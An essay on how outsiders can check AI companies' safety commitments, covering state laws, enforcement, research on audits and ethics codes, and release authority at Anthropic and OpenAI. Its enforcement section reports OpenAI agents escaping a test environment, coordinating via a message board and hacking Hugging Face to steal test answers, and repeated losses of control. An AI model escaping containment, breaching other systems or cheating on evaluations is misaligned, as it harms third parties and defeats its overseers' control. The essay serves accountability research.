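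The same case shows that a company may know little about how its customers use its product. After a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Even a sincere limit on use is hard to enforce once a customer has the model.

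OpenAI may be a second example. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI placed Astra at its framework's "Critical" level in August 2026, the company said it had also paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A pause like this sets a company back against its competitors. But the evidence for it is the company's own statement, so the entry on a claim sheet should stay provisional until someone can see which work stopped and for how long.

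### What a legal duty adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write themselves and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they do. The state does not decide how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving the government ways to verify what they say.

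Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on its abilities, its intended uses and the results of its risk assessments, according to Brookings. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer must explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages these risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company could apparently meet that duty with a thin framework, as long as it described the framework honestly.

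The laws in New York and Illinois follow a similar pattern and take effect in January 2027. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the description of Illinois's audit requirement comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

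| Rule | What the company must publish | What else it must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Follow the framework. Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
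| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety framework | Report incidents, and undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where publication helps to reduce risk | Follow the framework, give the EU's AI Office the full documents, and report serious incidents |

The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while $1 million is 0.005%. A fine of $1 million is a negligible direct cost for the largest developers, though it may still matter if it leads to lawsuits or bad publicity.

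SB 53 also makes a strict framework riskier to write, because a company that breaches it can now be fined as well as embarrassed. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less. The weakened commitments that Zhu counted would fit such advice, but many of those changes came before the law took effect, and the companies gave other reasons. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That should make it harder to revise a framework silently, though a general justification need not mention every weakened clause.

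Supporters and critics of these laws disagree mostly about verification. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits address part of that objection, but the first ones are more than a year away, and their value will depend on whether auditors examine daily work or only documents.

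### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California seems not to have fined any company under SB 53. In an early test of the law, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken both SB 53 and its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. No public enforcement action appears to have followed, and the ambiguous wording would have made a case difficult.

A bigger test came in July, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a message board that agents were using to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

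The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains how that could happen. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if its behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents had broken into another company's servers and hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stronger original bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

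The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on November 16. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, and mentions none under SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for one. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

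The suit matters for voluntary commitments because part of it concerns deception. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while it ignored its own policies and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. If a court accepts that argument, a company's safety promises could carry legal weight even where no AI law covers them. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

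OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It points to the technical report and the independent report it published after the hack, its notices to the affected organizations, and the safeguards it has since strengthened. It also says it has cooperated with Bonta's office and will continue to.

Bonta describes the investigation very differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says that OpenAI responded to a subpoena with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena power received little beyond what OpenAI had already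 published. The researchers who score these companies can't subpoena them, so their evidence could miss such incidents altogether.

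## Finding out whether engineering work changed

A company can keep a promise without changing anything if its engineers were already doing what it promised. Showing that a written rule changed technical work requires evidence that the work is different from before and that the rule is a plausible reason.

Researchers have tried to find out whether business strategies, codes of ethics, security technology, certificates and audits changed people's work. Writing a rule down or buying the right equipment often had little visible effect. Audits seem to have had more effect, mainly where the auditors came back.

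### Where execution breaks down

People can't follow a rule they don't know. Donald Sull, Rebecca Homkes and Charles Sull studied this problem in business strategy and published their results in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2015. London Business School's *Why senior managers can't name their firms' top priorities* describes their survey of 11,000 executives, leaders and managers from more than 400 companies. The researchers asked them to list their company's top three to five priorities. Even with five tries, only about half named the same single priority, and only a third could list the top three. Among people who had helped develop the strategy, the result was only slightly better than half.

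This question works better than asking managers how well they understand the strategy, because the answers can be marked right or wrong. It still measures knowledge rather than conduct. The sample also included people taking the school's own course on executing strategy, who may come from companies that struggle with it.

Managers also had trouble relying on other departments. Fewer than 10% trusted colleagues there to deliver all of the time, though that is a demanding standard. Some did the other department's work themselves, and others let their own commitments slip. Homkes attributes this mostly to people taking on too much work and feeling unable to refuse more. Pay made the problem worse, since employees tend to put the boss who rewards them ahead of another department.

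A promise to test every model before release depends on several departments in the same way. Researchers have to hand over a finished model, another team has to free up computing time, and a product team sets the launch date. Each team could meet its own targets while the testers still receive the model a week late. These handovers are therefore the first place to look for the effect of a safety commitment.

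### Reading a code of ethics

Knowing the rule may not be enough to change how engineers work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it works that way, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

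Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then answered the same 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Seven of the scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum.

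One scenario resembled a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer took code home before joining the competitor. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. The professionals answered these two as follows:

| Choice | With the ACM code (49 people) | Without it (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
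| Download the data to a personal drive to work at home | 5 (10%) | 6 (11%) |
| Write the software that evades the test | 21 (43%) | 21 (38%) |

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any scenario, for students or professionals. They also tracked whether the students opened the code of ethics or stayed on the page that described the company. The result was the same without the two students who did neither.

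The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56, a true gap of 20 percentage points would be significant only about half the time, even before correcting for the 11 scenarios tested. The largest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same action, but this gap was not significant after the correction. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to behave well. It also measured only what participants said they would do.

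Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seems to have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had chosen to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest showing developers how their decisions resemble well-known cases.

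Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect. The ACM code also differs from a frontier safety framework because it offers principles, while a good framework names a test, a threshold and a person who must act. The ACM code experiment is a reason to doubt that sending a framework to all staff will change their decisions, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that gives someone a task and a date.

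### Adopting security technology for show

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes symbolic adoption, in which an organization takes up a practice to look legitimate but keeps it apart from daily work, from substantive adoption, in which it builds the practice into its routines. The paper illustrates symbolic adoption with an alarm sticker on a window, which deters some burglars whether or not the house has an alarm. The distinction is close to Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, and Angst and colleagues tried to measure its consequences in American hospitals.

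Angst and colleagues followed about 4,000 hospitals in 2005, rising to 5,882 in 2013, and counted how many security technologies each one used, such as encryption or systems that detect intruders. They then matched these counts with 938 publicly reported data breaches. A list of technologies doesn't show whether staff use them properly. A hospital might run an outdated encryption method, or install a system without connecting it to the others or training anyone. So the researchers inferred the type of adoption from a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. They interpreted the group with steeply rising risk as symbolic adopters and the other as substantive adopters.

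In 2005 the predicted risk was almost the same in both groups. By 2013 it was 38 percentage points higher for the symbolic adopters. The risk rose faster for symbolic adopters with more security technologies. Among substantive adopters, more technology was associated with a higher risk at the start and no significant change in the trend. Angst and colleagues had expected more technology to reduce breaches, but it didn't in either group. They suggest that publicity about new security systems attracts hackers. Another possibility is that hospitals with better equipment discover more of their breaches.

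Angst and colleagues put hospitals in the symbolic group because of their breaches, so we can't conclude from that group's higher number of breaches that adopting for show caused them. Independent support comes from a second step, in which they predicted which hospitals would adopt for show. Six of their seven predictions held. Symbolic adopters tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, religious, slower to take up new IT, and members of smaller hospital groups. Contrary to the prediction, teaching hospitals were more often substantive adopters. But a small, old hospital might also have more breaches because it can't afford skilled staff, even if it didn't adopt for show.

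The figures also imply that the symbolic group was small. Only 121 hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if those in the symbolic group had at least a 38% risk, the group can hardly have contained more than about 320 of the 5,882 hospitals, or one in twenty. The total of 938 also needs careful interpretation, because Angst and colleagues counted a breach in a hospital group as a breach at every hospital in it.

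The most useful result for judging an AI company is that having more security technologies did not predict fewer breaches. A count of a company's safety policies or tools deserves as little trust until there is evidence that staff use them. Breach risk for substantive adopters rose at first and leveled off only after about a year, so the first release under a new framework may be a poor test of it.

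### Certificates and repeated audits

Certification brings in an outside auditor to check the work. To certify a company's information security under ISO 27001, the best-known standard of its kind, the auditor compares the company's practices with a published list of requirements. Companies can still pass without changing much. Facilities certified under ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, had no better environmental performance as a group than uncertified ones, and only those that implemented the standard well performed better.

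*Making Sense of Certification Internalization* (Danylak, Lins and colleagues, 2022) examines how certification requirements become part of daily work. It draws on 60 articles and 16 interviews with people from five IT and cloud companies and eight certification bodies or related organizations. Most of these worked with security or data protection certificates other than ISO 27001.

Many interviewees found the preparation especially valuable because they had to compare every requirement with what staff actually did. One company found that it should check employees' access rights more automatically and before problems arose, and it changed its procedure. But the preparation could also change very little. A certificate required one company to record how it processed data, but the company had no tool for this and decided that knowing where to find the information was enough.

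The audit is partly a negotiation. Auditors can report that a company fails a requirement, and the company can argue that the auditors have misunderstood it. Some companies persuaded auditors to interpret a requirement differently. People at other companies deliberately pointed auditors to failings there, because an outside finding would force their colleagues to act. One interviewee said that an external demand created "a completely different urgency and importance" inside the company.

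Practice changed most over repeated audits. One auditor described a company that ignored a recommendation for two years, until the problem almost became a major failing. Companies that first sought a certificate because of outside pressure often came to value it for the improvements it brought. Danylak and colleagues conclude that upkeep between audits matters more than earlier research had assumed.

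They relied on what people told them and did not measure security before and after. They also suspect that the companies willing to talk were the successful ones, because the auditors gave more mixed accounts.

### Audited controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American company law provides a harder test because it produces two judgments of the same controls. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 302, managers report whether their controls over financial reporting work, including those in IT systems. Section 404 adds a review supervised by outside auditors.

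Among companies whose controls failed the Section 404 review, 90% had reported under Section 302 that their controls were effective in the same period. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) cites this figure from earlier research and concludes that auditors often "educate" managers about weaknesses. This is stronger evidence of overconfident self-reports than the correlations in Gerow's review, because here someone checked the controls that the companies had reported on.

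Auditors gave an adverse opinion in 16.9% of cases in 2004, 10.3% in 2005 and about 2% by 2009. Companies may have fixed their controls once auditors began to look, or they may have become better at convincing auditors. Westland mentions both explanations, and the decline fits either one.

A measure that doesn't depend on the audit can help. Westland compared the reports with 213 publicly known security breaches at companies listed on the two main US exchanges. In Westland's model, a negative Section 404 opinion goes with about 8.5% more breaches, while a positive Section 302 report by managers goes with about 2.9% fewer, so the outside review was more informative. But it did poorly at predicting hacking, and it had rated controls effective in 88% of the cases where a breach involved a portable device, such as a lost laptop, which financial auditors mostly don't look for. The breach data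 are also incomplete, since industry estimates suggest that companies report only 3% to 30% of their breaches.

Li, Peters and colleagues (2010), in *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems*, used a different outcome, the accuracy of a company's forecasts of its own earnings. Managers base these forecasts partly on data from their financial systems, so bad controls should lead to bad forecasts. The study covered 3,025 annual reports from 2004 to 2006:

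| Finding under Section 404 | Annual reports | Average forecast error, as a share of the stock price |
|---|---|---|
| Controls effective | 2,708 | 0.9% |
| Serious weakness outside IT | 277 | 1.6% |
| Serious weakness in IT | 40 | 4.1% |

Companies with IT weaknesses were smaller and lost money more often, which also makes earnings harder to predict. The link remained after Li and colleagues controlled for such differences, and it came mainly from weaknesses in how systems processed data. The size of the gap is uncertain because the last group had only 40 reports. Still, the result suggests that auditors' findings reflected real problems in the technical work, because a number the auditors had not produced was worse where they had found a fault.

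These studies suggest that an audit is most likely to change practice when the auditor can inspect the work itself, when somebody must fix what the auditor finds, and when the auditor returns to check. They don't isolate the effect of an audit, since none of them compared similar companies with and without one. Readers can use the same three conditions to judge the audits that Illinois will require of AI companies.

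### What staff at AI companies report

Published language is a poor guide to how AI companies work. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted terms in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from late 2015 to mid-2025. Mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, the year OpenAI dissolved the team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power. These are raw counts, so some of the rise may reflect longer or more numerous articles, and OpenAI's other safety work may have grown.

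Interviews come closer to showing whether engineering work changed. Metcalf and colleagues (2019) studied "ethics owners", the staff whose job is to make a technology company's ethical principles work in practice, and found that they tended to turn responsibility into a matter of managing processes. Orr and Davis (2020) found that AI practitioners felt more powerful institutions had taken responsibility away from them. Griffin and colleagues (2025) report that developers gain ethical expertise while the debates about ethics take place outside their communities.

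*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on whether written principles change products. In interviews, technology workers responsible for building ethics into products said that policies, practices and outcomes did not match. They described product launches taking priority, numerical goals that ethical work was hard to measure against, and frequent reorganizations that broke up the relationships the work relied on. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern, with practitioners describing companies that mostly reacted to outside pressure.

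These accounts fit decoupling well, but people whose work meets resistance may notice its failures more than its successes. The interviews by Ali and Rakova also took place before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. They concern broad principles such as fairness, so they can't show whether companies follow a framework with specific tests and thresholds more closely. To find that out, an interviewer would ask testers and engineers to describe the most recent release step by step, and then the last release before the framework existed.

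### What 480 incidents can show

AI failures in public use can also show whether organizations monitor their systems day to day. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, published in May 2026, looked for signs of monitoring in news and other reports on 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. The organizations' own monitoring detected 24 of the incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the rest to light.

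The paper then checked both groups against the EU AI Act's rule on monitoring high-risk systems after release. It counted 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant, but only 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). It calls this its most consequential finding and recommends improving monitoring first.

The comparison is weaker than these percentages suggest because the coding is partly circular. One of the two signs of monitoring was how the incident came to light, and the other was a set of keywords in the reports. An incident caught by a company's monitoring was therefore likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The coding was also automatic, and nobody has yet compared it with legal experts' judgment. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the law in 2024, so a low rate doesn't mean companies broke it.

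The paper warns about selection bias. Organizations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix before anyone else notices. Counting those missing problems could reverse the headline figure. If only 2% of the problems caught internally became public, the 24 known cases would represent 1,200, and companies would have caught 72% of all the problems themselves (1,200 out of 1,656). The 5% figure is a share of the problems in the database, so it doesn't measure how well companies monitor their systems.

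In 57.5% of the incidents, the reports mentioned some form of recall, suspension or withdrawal, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Signs of continuous monitoring appeared in only 9.4%. News reports can therefore show that a company changed course, but they are poor evidence of what it did beforehand.

People with access to a company's systems can see much more. In 2026, for example, outside testers found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring, and the developer then extended its coverage.

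### The traces that changed work leaves

If a commitment alters engineering work, it should leave records that staff create in the course of that work and not for publication. The most useful ones are these:

| Trace | What would indicate a change | How it could mislead | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | The release system won't publish a model until someone attaches a finished test report | Staff can override it or attach an empty report | Anyone can ask how it works and how often staff override it. An auditor can try to get past it |
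| Blocked or delayed launches | A dated decision to hold back a model, with the reason | The company may blame safety for a delay with another cause | Anyone can ask for the number and dates. Checking the reasons takes internal records |
| Budget | Money and computing time reserved for testing, and then used | The company may relabel work it already did | Anyone can ask for the share spent each year. An auditor can check usage logs |
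| Tickets (the entries engineers use to assign and track tasks) | Tasks that cite the framework and lead to changes in code or tests | Staff can create or close tickets in bulk before an audit | Auditors, regulators and courts |
| Staff time | More testers, or more hours spent on each model | The company may rename existing jobs | Anyone can ask for headcount. Testers can confirm the hours |

Each trace needs a comparison with the time before the commitment. Suppose a company promises in January that managers will approve a release only after they have read the test report. For the two releases before the promise, testers finished their reports five and three days after approval. For the two releases after it, they finished eight and six days before approval. The order of the work has changed, and the promise is a plausible cause. If the reports had always come before approval, the promise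 would only have described what the company already did.

Even if the order of work changed, the promise may not be the cause. If a competitor that made no such promise changed the order of its work at the same time, that would suggest another cause, such as a new law. For large developers, a change since January 2026 may be due more to California's law than to the original promise.

A company that has never blocked a launch may have a gate that doesn't work, or it may prepare well. Suppose a working gate would hold up one release in ten. The chance of no delays in four releases would be 0.9⁴, or 66%, so four releases without a delay are almost no evidence either way. Over 20 releases the chance falls to 12%, and a company with no delays should be able to explain why. Overrides are easier to interpret. If managers released a model while its test report was missing, the gate failed, whatever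 happened to the model afterwards.

An outsider without legal powers can reasonably ask for dates, counts and shares, because these reveal little about how a model works. For each major release, the company could give the dates of testers' first access to the final model, their report and the approval, along with the number of overrides. It could also publish the share of computing time that went to safety testing each quarter. If the company refuses, the entry on the claim sheet is "not disclosed".

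Tickets contain technical details and employees' names, so a company has good reasons not to publish them. It can let an independent auditor read a sample instead, as long as the auditor chooses the sample. If staff had closed one in ten safety tickets without doing the work, a random sample of 30 safety tickets would include at least one of those closed without work about 96% of the time.

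## Finding out who understands the commitment and who can stop a release

Records can show that a rule changed past work, but people have to apply the rule to the next model. They need to agree on what it requires, and someone needs the authority to hold back a release. Research on social alignment, in which business and technical managers understand and are committed to each other's plans, mostly concerns agreement. Research on executive power helps with the question of authority.

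### Measuring understanding in ten insurance units

Reich and Benbasat studied ten business units in three large Canadian life insurance companies. Each unit had its own IT department, with between 9 and 100 staff. Reich and Benbasat (1996), in *Measuring the Linkage Between Business and Information Technology Objectives*, compared four ways to find out whether business and IT executives understood each other:

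- See whether the written business and IT plans refer to each other.
- Ask each side to name the other's current objectives.
- Ask both sides what IT should do for the unit in the long run, and compare the answers.
- Ask executives to rate the relationship themselves.

They considered the second and third the most promising. Researchers could use executives' own ratings in place of the second if they took some precautions. Checking the written plans was not among the most promising. This is a warning about safety frameworks, because a company can easily cite its framework in every engineering plan.

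In the next study, *Factors that influence the social dimension of alignment*, Reich and Benbasat (2000) asked why some units scored better than others. They interviewed executives for two to three hours each and read plans and committee minutes. The journal's abstract gives the total as 57 interviews with 45 people, but the version reprinted in Galliers and Leidner's *Strategic Information Management* (2003) gives it as 45 interviews with 37 people.

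Executives had short-term alignment if they knew each other's plans for the next year or two, and long-term alignment if they shared a vision of what IT would contribute. A unit scored high on short-term alignment if IT executives could name the unit's current objectives and business executives could name most of IT's main projects. The head of one low-scoring unit thought the head of IT "probably has his own strategies" but had not got around to reading them.

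Reich and Benbasat added commitment to their definition only after the study had begun, so they measured understanding alone. An executive who understood the IT plan might still have refused to fund it. They also averaged the two sides' scores, which can hide cases where one side understands the other much better than the reverse. At an AI company, safety staff might know the launch schedule well while the launch team knew nothing about the safety tests.

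### What predicted understanding

Reich and Benbasat expected four factors to matter. One was shared domain knowledge, which they judged by whether IT executives had worked in the business and business executives had managed IT. The others were the success of earlier IT projects, the amount of contact between the two sides, and how closely they planned together. Seven of the units show how these factors combined:

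| Unit | What stood out | Knew each other's current plans | Shared a long-term vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of IT with ten years in business roles, and one meeting that voted on all projects | High | High |
| 9 | Executives with experience on both sides, despite several flawed IT projects | High | Moderate |
| 10 | A small team that had built its own systems together | High | None |
| 5 | Head of the unit with a master's degree in computer science | Moderate | High |
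| 6 | A former market leader that had lost its direction | Moderate | None |
| 3 | A new unit with frequent contact but no settled short-term objectives | Low to moderate | High |
| 4 | Director of systems absent from the senior committee | Low | None |

All four factors helped explain short-term alignment, but only shared domain knowledge helped explain long-term alignment. Visions for IT received approval and funding in planning meetings but did not originate there. In unit 5, the vision seems to have come mostly from the unit's head, who knew computing well and had the authority to set a direction.

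Unit 1 had built up its shared knowledge over a decade. Its IT staff visited each of 20 sales branches at least once a year. When its senior vice president asked the heads of IT at North America's top 20 life insurers who had been in a sales office in the past year, only unit 1's head of IT raised a hand.

Unit 4 was the opposite. Its director of systems had spent 18 years in corporate IT and had no access to the senior committee. A system budgeted at $1 million had already cost $7 million, and the unit expected the total to double. One executive explained why IT was easy to blame: "He's not even in the meeting." The director had complete control of the IT budget, which frightened him because nobody from the business told him what to spend it on.

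Unit 3 is the most relevant case for safety commitments. Its executives had plenty of contact and a shared long-term vision, but they couldn't name short-term objectives because the unit hadn't set any. Similarly, an AI company's staff may all care about safety while nobody can explain what would stop next month's release. More meetings won't help if the company's safety framework doesn't define the conditions for stopping one.

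The study can suggest causes but can't establish them. It covered ten units in one industry, mostly around 1992. One researcher rated both the factors and the results, and a colleague checked the reasoning. Reich and Benbasat also changed unit 2's long-term rating from high to low, and after unit 10's result didn't fit their model, they decided that their scale had underrated that unit's shared knowledge.

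### Shared language, committees and advice

In *Antecedents of IS Strategic Alignment*, Preston and Karahanna (2009) proposed that business and IT strategies match when the chief information officer and the other top managers agree about what IT is for. They expected this agreement to depend on a shared language, a chief information officer who knows the business, top managers who know what IT can do, and the formal and informal settings in which these people meet.

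According to the blog post *How to Achieve IS Strategic Alignment* (2009), shared understanding explained 48.3% of the variation in how well business and IT strategies matched. That is close to the 46% Gerow found by combining questionnaire studies, but far above the 7% Gerow found for fit studies. Even at 48.3%, other factors account for more than half of the variation. Executives who agree about a safety rule may still lack the staff or time to carry it out.

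In *How Social Capital Among Information Technology and Business Units Drives Operational Alignment*, Wagner, Beimborn and Weitzel argue that researchers have concentrated too much on executives and should also study the regular staff involved in daily operations. For a safety commitment, those staff are the testers and engineers who handle the model.

Lahdelma's *Network Adjacency in Shaping Intra-Organizational Perceptions about Strategic IT-Business Alignment* (2013) mapped who talked to whom in one energy company and compared pairs of people. Two people tended to see the relationship between IT and the business similarly if they worked in the same department, discussed work with each other or asked each other for advice. Friendship and membership of cross-departmental groups such as steering committees had no significant effect. People's experience of a recent IT decision also mattered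 for how well they thought IT served the business and whether they agreed with each other.

The result is a reason not to treat a safety committee on an organization chart as evidence of shared understanding. It's better to ask whom the release manager calls when a test result looks odd. Still, one company can't prove that committees are useless, and people with similar views may all be wrong.

### Which kinds of power give influence

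Understanding the rule doesn't help much if nobody listens to the people who apply it. The third essay in Gerow's dissertation is a survey study of how chief information officers influence other executives' commitment to IT projects. Three kinds of power went with more influence:

- Structural power comes from the officer's formal position in the company.
- Expert power comes from knowing both the business and the technology.
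- Prestige power comes from connections with important people.

The link between power and influence was stronger for officers with more political skill. These findings are associations, so influence may also lead to power, for example when executives promote an officer whose advice they already follow.

If the findings carry over to AI companies, a head of safety who sits on the executive team but can't discuss the product, or whom nobody consults informally, may have little effect on decisions. Influence that comes from expertise and connections also leaves with the person, so rules about who can stop a release should still work after staff change.

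### Questions for an AI company

An interviewer can first check whether the people involved give the same account of the rule, using Reich and Benbasat's approach and asking them separately for facts about the next release. Collecting matched answers from two sides is practical. *The Effect of Social Capital* (Karahanna and Preston, 2013) did so with chief information officers and other top managers at 81 American hospitals.

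The table below shows what the answers might look like at a fictional company.

| Question | Framework | Head of testing | Release manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which result triggers the rule? | Any one test above the threshold | Any one test above the threshold | Two tests above the threshold |
| Who decides what happens then? | The chief executive, after advice from a safety group | The safety group | The chief executive |
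| What if testing is unfinished on launch day? | No provision | The launch waits | The launch goes ahead, and testing continues |

Both people could sincerely say they understand the framework. The head of testing has the trigger right but thinks the safety group has a veto. The release manager knows who decides but would miss a single bad result. The company is at fault in the last row, because its framework doesn't cover the most likely problem. An average agreement score would hide these problems, so the individual answers are worth keeping.

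It also matters whether safety staff are present when the company makes decisions. Reich and Benbasat suspected that a steering committee that discussed IT separately from other business could make understanding worse. A safety committee that meets after the product team has announced a launch date may have the same weakness. An outsider can ask whether the head of testing attended the meeting that set the date.

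A person may have the power to advise against a release, to withhold a required signature, or to stop the release directly. The company should be able to name who holds each power and who can overrule that person. It should also explain who can dismiss or reassign them, since a veto is weaker if the people whose releases it blocks can remove its holder.

These questions apply to training and internal use as well as release. A company that withholds a model from the public may still run thousands of its own AI agents on it.

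### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Published documents give part of the answer for Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises on safety? | The Responsible Scaling Officer, and outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice |
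| Who watches over the decision? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse a decision |

According to Anthropic's policy page, the Trust has had a role in outside reviews only since April 2026, when it also gained a right to regular briefings. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the February version requires approval from both the board and the Trust if the company goes ahead partly because a model adds little to existing risk.

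The Responsible Scaling Officer has a veto if a release needs the agreement of both the officer and the chief executive, but is only an adviser if the chief executive can go ahead after hearing the officer's objection. Anyone judging Anthropic's commitments should ask what happens when the two disagree, and whether they ever have.

Anthropic has also clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require a pause. This removes a possible excuse for not pausing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pause.

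The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's chain from advice to decision to oversight. In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as the one California's law requires. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

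Having two documents complicates the claim sheet. OpenAI says they overlap and together describe its practices, but that the older one may go beyond what the law requires. A claim about who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group may therefore be harder to enforce than a claim about unacceptable risk, depending on which document each appears in.

OpenAI's arrangements were also changing in the summer of 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, reports that the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. That might bring safety work closer to the engineers, or it might leave nobody in charge of it. An outsider can ask who now performs each of the team's former duties and whether those people are also responsible for launch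 dates.

That same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it improved its safeguards and rewrote the Preparedness Framework. Somebody at OpenAI can evidently halt training, but it's less clear whether anyone could have done so against the leadership's wishes, or could have prevented the leadership from resuming it.

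Outside studies offer mixed evidence about Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of its framework low on governance, while Wang and colleagues credited Google with giving its trust and safety teams real power. A team with a say over ordinary products might have none over a frontier model, so the questions about vetoes and overruling need separate answers for products and frontier models.

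Ways to report a problem are useful, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a release. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its scaling policy. In 2026 the company added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That could reveal misunderstandings early, since people may ask a question long before they would accuse anyone.

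### The dismissals at OpenAI

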